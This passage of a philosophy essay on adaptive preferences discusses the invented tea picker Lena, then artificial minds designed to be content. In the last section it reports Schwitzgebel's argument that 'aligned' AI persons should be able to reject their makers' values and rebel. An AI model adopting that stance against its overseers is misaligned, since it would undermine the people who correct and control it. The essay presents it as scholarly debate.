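A utilitarian might prefer a smaller change. In their introduction, Sen and Williams consider the view that a thing has value only if someone wants it, but that its value needn't depend on how *much* anyone wants it. Freedom could then be highly valuable even if someone wanted it only faintly, but it would suddenly become worthless if oppression removed that faint wish. Sen and Williams think freedom can be valuable even to someone who lacks the courage to want it.

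Adaptation can distort capability measures too. Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities, whereas Sen leaves the choice to public discussion, where people who have learned to expect little may not ask for things they think they will never get. Others may have an opportunity and pass it up because they believe it isn't meant for people like them. LibreTexts reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study of Britons born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. A measure that recorded only their opportunities would not show this influence.

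It is unclear how common such adaptation is. David Clark examined the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for it. The Bengal survey is suggestive, but it doesn't show what the widows wanted. They may have had low standards for good health or been unwilling to complain to a stranger.

### Who may call a preference adaptive

Lena is an invented tea picker whose employer pays women half as much as men for the same work. At home the men eat first and leave her too little. She is anaemic and never learned to read, but she says she has all she wants.

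On Elster's account, Lena's preferences are adaptive only if she wanted more and unconsciously gave it up. But she may never have wanted more. Serene Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences by their relation to a person's basic flourishing, meaning the minimum of a good human life, on which different cultures largely agree. A preference is adaptive if

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing,
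- she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and
- we don't think she would have formed it in better conditions.

If Lena really prefers to eat less than she needs, her preference probably meets all three conditions. She can still think for herself and reason well about her options, because Khader's definition concerns how a preference affects someone's life and where it came from.

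Khader also warns that observers can easily misread people like Lena. If Lena would gladly eat more but her husband would beat her for it, they may mistake an obstacle for a preference. If she goes without so that her daughter can stay at school, they may overlook the trade-off. If her small meals are part of a religious fast she values, they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. In the first two cases, a lecture on nutrition would be useless because she already wants more food.

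Khader proposes that aid workers discuss a suspected adaptive preference with the people who have it, find out how it affects their lives and look for a way forward together. This seems much better than overriding them. But Elster, discussing Jürgen Habermas's hope that public debate will produce agreement, cites evidence that minorities tend to conform just to reduce dissonance. Villagers may also agree with an aid worker because the worker controls the money, so their agreement is more convincing if they were free to send the worker away.

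The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that people have used the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well. The dismissal can easily become circular. An observer who assumes that deafness must be bad will treat a contented deaf person as someone who has adapted, and then nothing deaf people tell her could change her mind. Someone born deaf may also never have wanted to hear, in which case her contentment can't come from giving up that desire.

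Khader's definition helps here only if we already know whether being deaf is compatible with basic flourishing, and deaf people's own reports are some of the best evidence on that question. The surveys that found lasting falls in happiness after people became disabled don't answer it, because they report averages, follow people who lost abilities they once had, and don't separate the effects of the disability itself from those of lost work or hostile treatment.

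Lena's contentment is different, though it may seem to deserve the same respect, because her anaemia makes her tired and ill whatever she thinks of it. We can establish this without first deciding that her contentment is a mistake. But if she says she enjoys picking tea, we have no more reason to doubt her than to doubt anyone else who says they like their job.

### Explaining the harm by what people want

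On a desire theory, an opportunity matters only if it affects the satisfaction of Lena's desires. A desire theorist therefore can't simply say that she has too few opportunities, but can say that she would have had more satisfied desires in better conditions. Suppose her present desires have a total strength of 8 and are all satisfied. With fair pay and an education, she would have had desires with a total strength of 20, of which 15 were satisfied and 5 frustrated. Her net score would have been 15 − 5 = 10 instead of 8, so deprivation has lowered her score by 2 points.

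This explanation depends on the numbers. If only 12 of the 20 points were satisfied, her score would be 12 − 8 = 4, and deprivation would have left her 4 points better off. Elster objected to this result in the case of the villagers. The explanation also depends on counting the total rather than the proportion, since Lena already has 100 per cent of her points satisfied.

Heathwood's test of genuine attraction offers a second explanation. If nothing about half pay appeals to Lena and she has resigned herself to it, she gains nothing by getting it. Resignation probably explains much of what looks like satisfaction among the poor. But this explanation doesn't cover people who take real delight in small mercies.

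A third explanation is that Lena has desires she hasn't mentioned. For instance, she presumably wants not to feel faint. This is often the most plausible explanation for real people, but it implies that she hasn't adapted as completely as the example supposes.

Dale Dorsey, who invented the case of Faith and the pill, has argued that whether a preference is adaptive never matters in itself. This fits what Bruckner says about adaptive preferences that people endorse on reflection. If Lena took up singing because she couldn't afford a radio, singing is no worse for her than for anyone else.

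Rosa Terlazzo thinks the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in her life and bad for her from another. Lena's present life may suit her better than any alternative, judged by what she wants at forty. But it may have been bad for the ten-year-old Lena, who could have grown up to want something else and get it. This seems right, and it makes the case for sending Lena's daughter to school much stronger than the case for making Lena discontented.

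### Where the fault lies

The fault in a case like Lena's might be the preference itself, how it arose, or the unjust options. We can separate these by changing one at a time.

Suppose a monk and a prisoner both want one bowl of rice a day. The monk could eat more but chooses not to, while the prisoner gets one bowl and has learned to want no more. Only the prisoner seems to have a complaint, so the problem can't lie only in what they want. It also can't lie only in the fact that a preference adapted to circumstances, because Ilona's preference for teaching adapted to the loss of her voice and nobody had wronged her.

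Suppose instead that Lena's sister does the same work for the same wage and is furious about it. Her preferences haven't adapted, but the employer treats her just as unjustly as it treats Lena. So the injustice is in the options the sisters have. Adaptation hides the injustice, because Lena doesn't complain as her sister might, and so gives the employer no reason to look at the wages.

The preference itself becomes a problem once the options improve. If the estate opened free evening classes and Lena stayed away because she thought reading was for men, her outlook would be holding her back where injustice no longer was. Even then, the remedy would be to let her try a class, and she might reasonably decide she would rather rest.

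Whether Lena is satisfied, whether she is well off and whether she has a complaint of justice are therefore separate questions. The table shows the answers for four versions of her life. In the table, how well off she is depends on her health, education and income, as an objective-list theorist might hold.

| Lena's situation | Satisfied? | Well off? | Complaint of justice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pay, anaemic, wants nothing more | Yes | No | Yes |
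| Half pay, but a legacy pays for good food, a doctor and a tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal pay, healthy and educated, but longs to be a famous singer | No | Yes | No |
| Equal pay and plenty of food, but an incurable illness, to which she is reconciled | Yes | No | No |

A desire theorist would fill in the second column of answers differently, since on the simple theory the first Lena is doing well. But even this theorist can accept the last column. The legacy makes Lena well off on any theory, and her employer still owes her the other half of her wages. So someone who thinks wellbeing is just satisfaction can still think a contented person may have something to complain about.

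### Minds designed to be content

Lena could have grown up to want more, but an artificial mind might never have wanted anything except the work its makers gave it. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends making such minds. He imagines robots with roughly human intelligence that find clean laundry immensely rewarding. He thinks it would be wrong to overwrite an existing person's desires with this one, or to keep a robot at work after it had reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry. But a robot that wants to do laundry from the start isn't working against its will, so he denies that it is a slave. Its makers also haven't turned a philosopher into a launderer, because without this robot there would have been a different one or none. And it is hard to say that a contented launderer makes the world worse.

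In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) object to creating minds like Douglas Adams's talking cow, which is eager for diners to eat it. They blame the cow's designers for its lack of self-respect, because it doesn't see that its life matters more than the diners' meal. They are less sure about a conscious space probe that gladly dives into the Sun for science, since that is a cause worth dying for. They compare this probe with a second one that grows up among other robots, explores different values and freely chooses the same mission. The two may reason and feel alike at the end, but only the second had a chance to want something else. Schwitzgebel and Garza would give that chance to every artificial mind with human-like powers of reflection.

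Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers servants that are joyful, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. He still thinks their makers impair their autonomy, because the servants want only to serve and can't shed that desire. He rejects the defence that they would otherwise not exist, since a couple who had a child to sell it into slavery would act wrongly even if the child's life were worth living. But he worries that he may be treating these minds too much like human ones. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that a lack of self-respect is a flaw whether it is built in or learned, as when women in sexist societies learn to put men's interests far above their own. He concludes that artificial persons should be able to reject their makers' values and even rebel against oppression. He expects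 classical utilitarians to disagree, since a world full of delighted servants would contain much pleasure and very little suffering.

Some objections to value-adjustment don't apply to a mind designed to be content, because it has no earlier values to override. St. Jules's case against Arneson's pill relied on attitudes that Arneson already had. Khader's third condition is also hard to apply, because a robot with different desires from the start would arguably be a different robot. Critics must therefore object to the desires themselves or to the makers' reasons for choosing them. Their case is strong against a robot that wants whatever its owner wants, since it would welcome its own mistreatment if its owner wanted that. It is weaker against a robot that loves laundry for its own sake, has other interests and would leave a cruel owner. Bales himself allows that a mind with a wider range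 of desires, many of which it could give up, might serve people to some extent without losing its autonomy.
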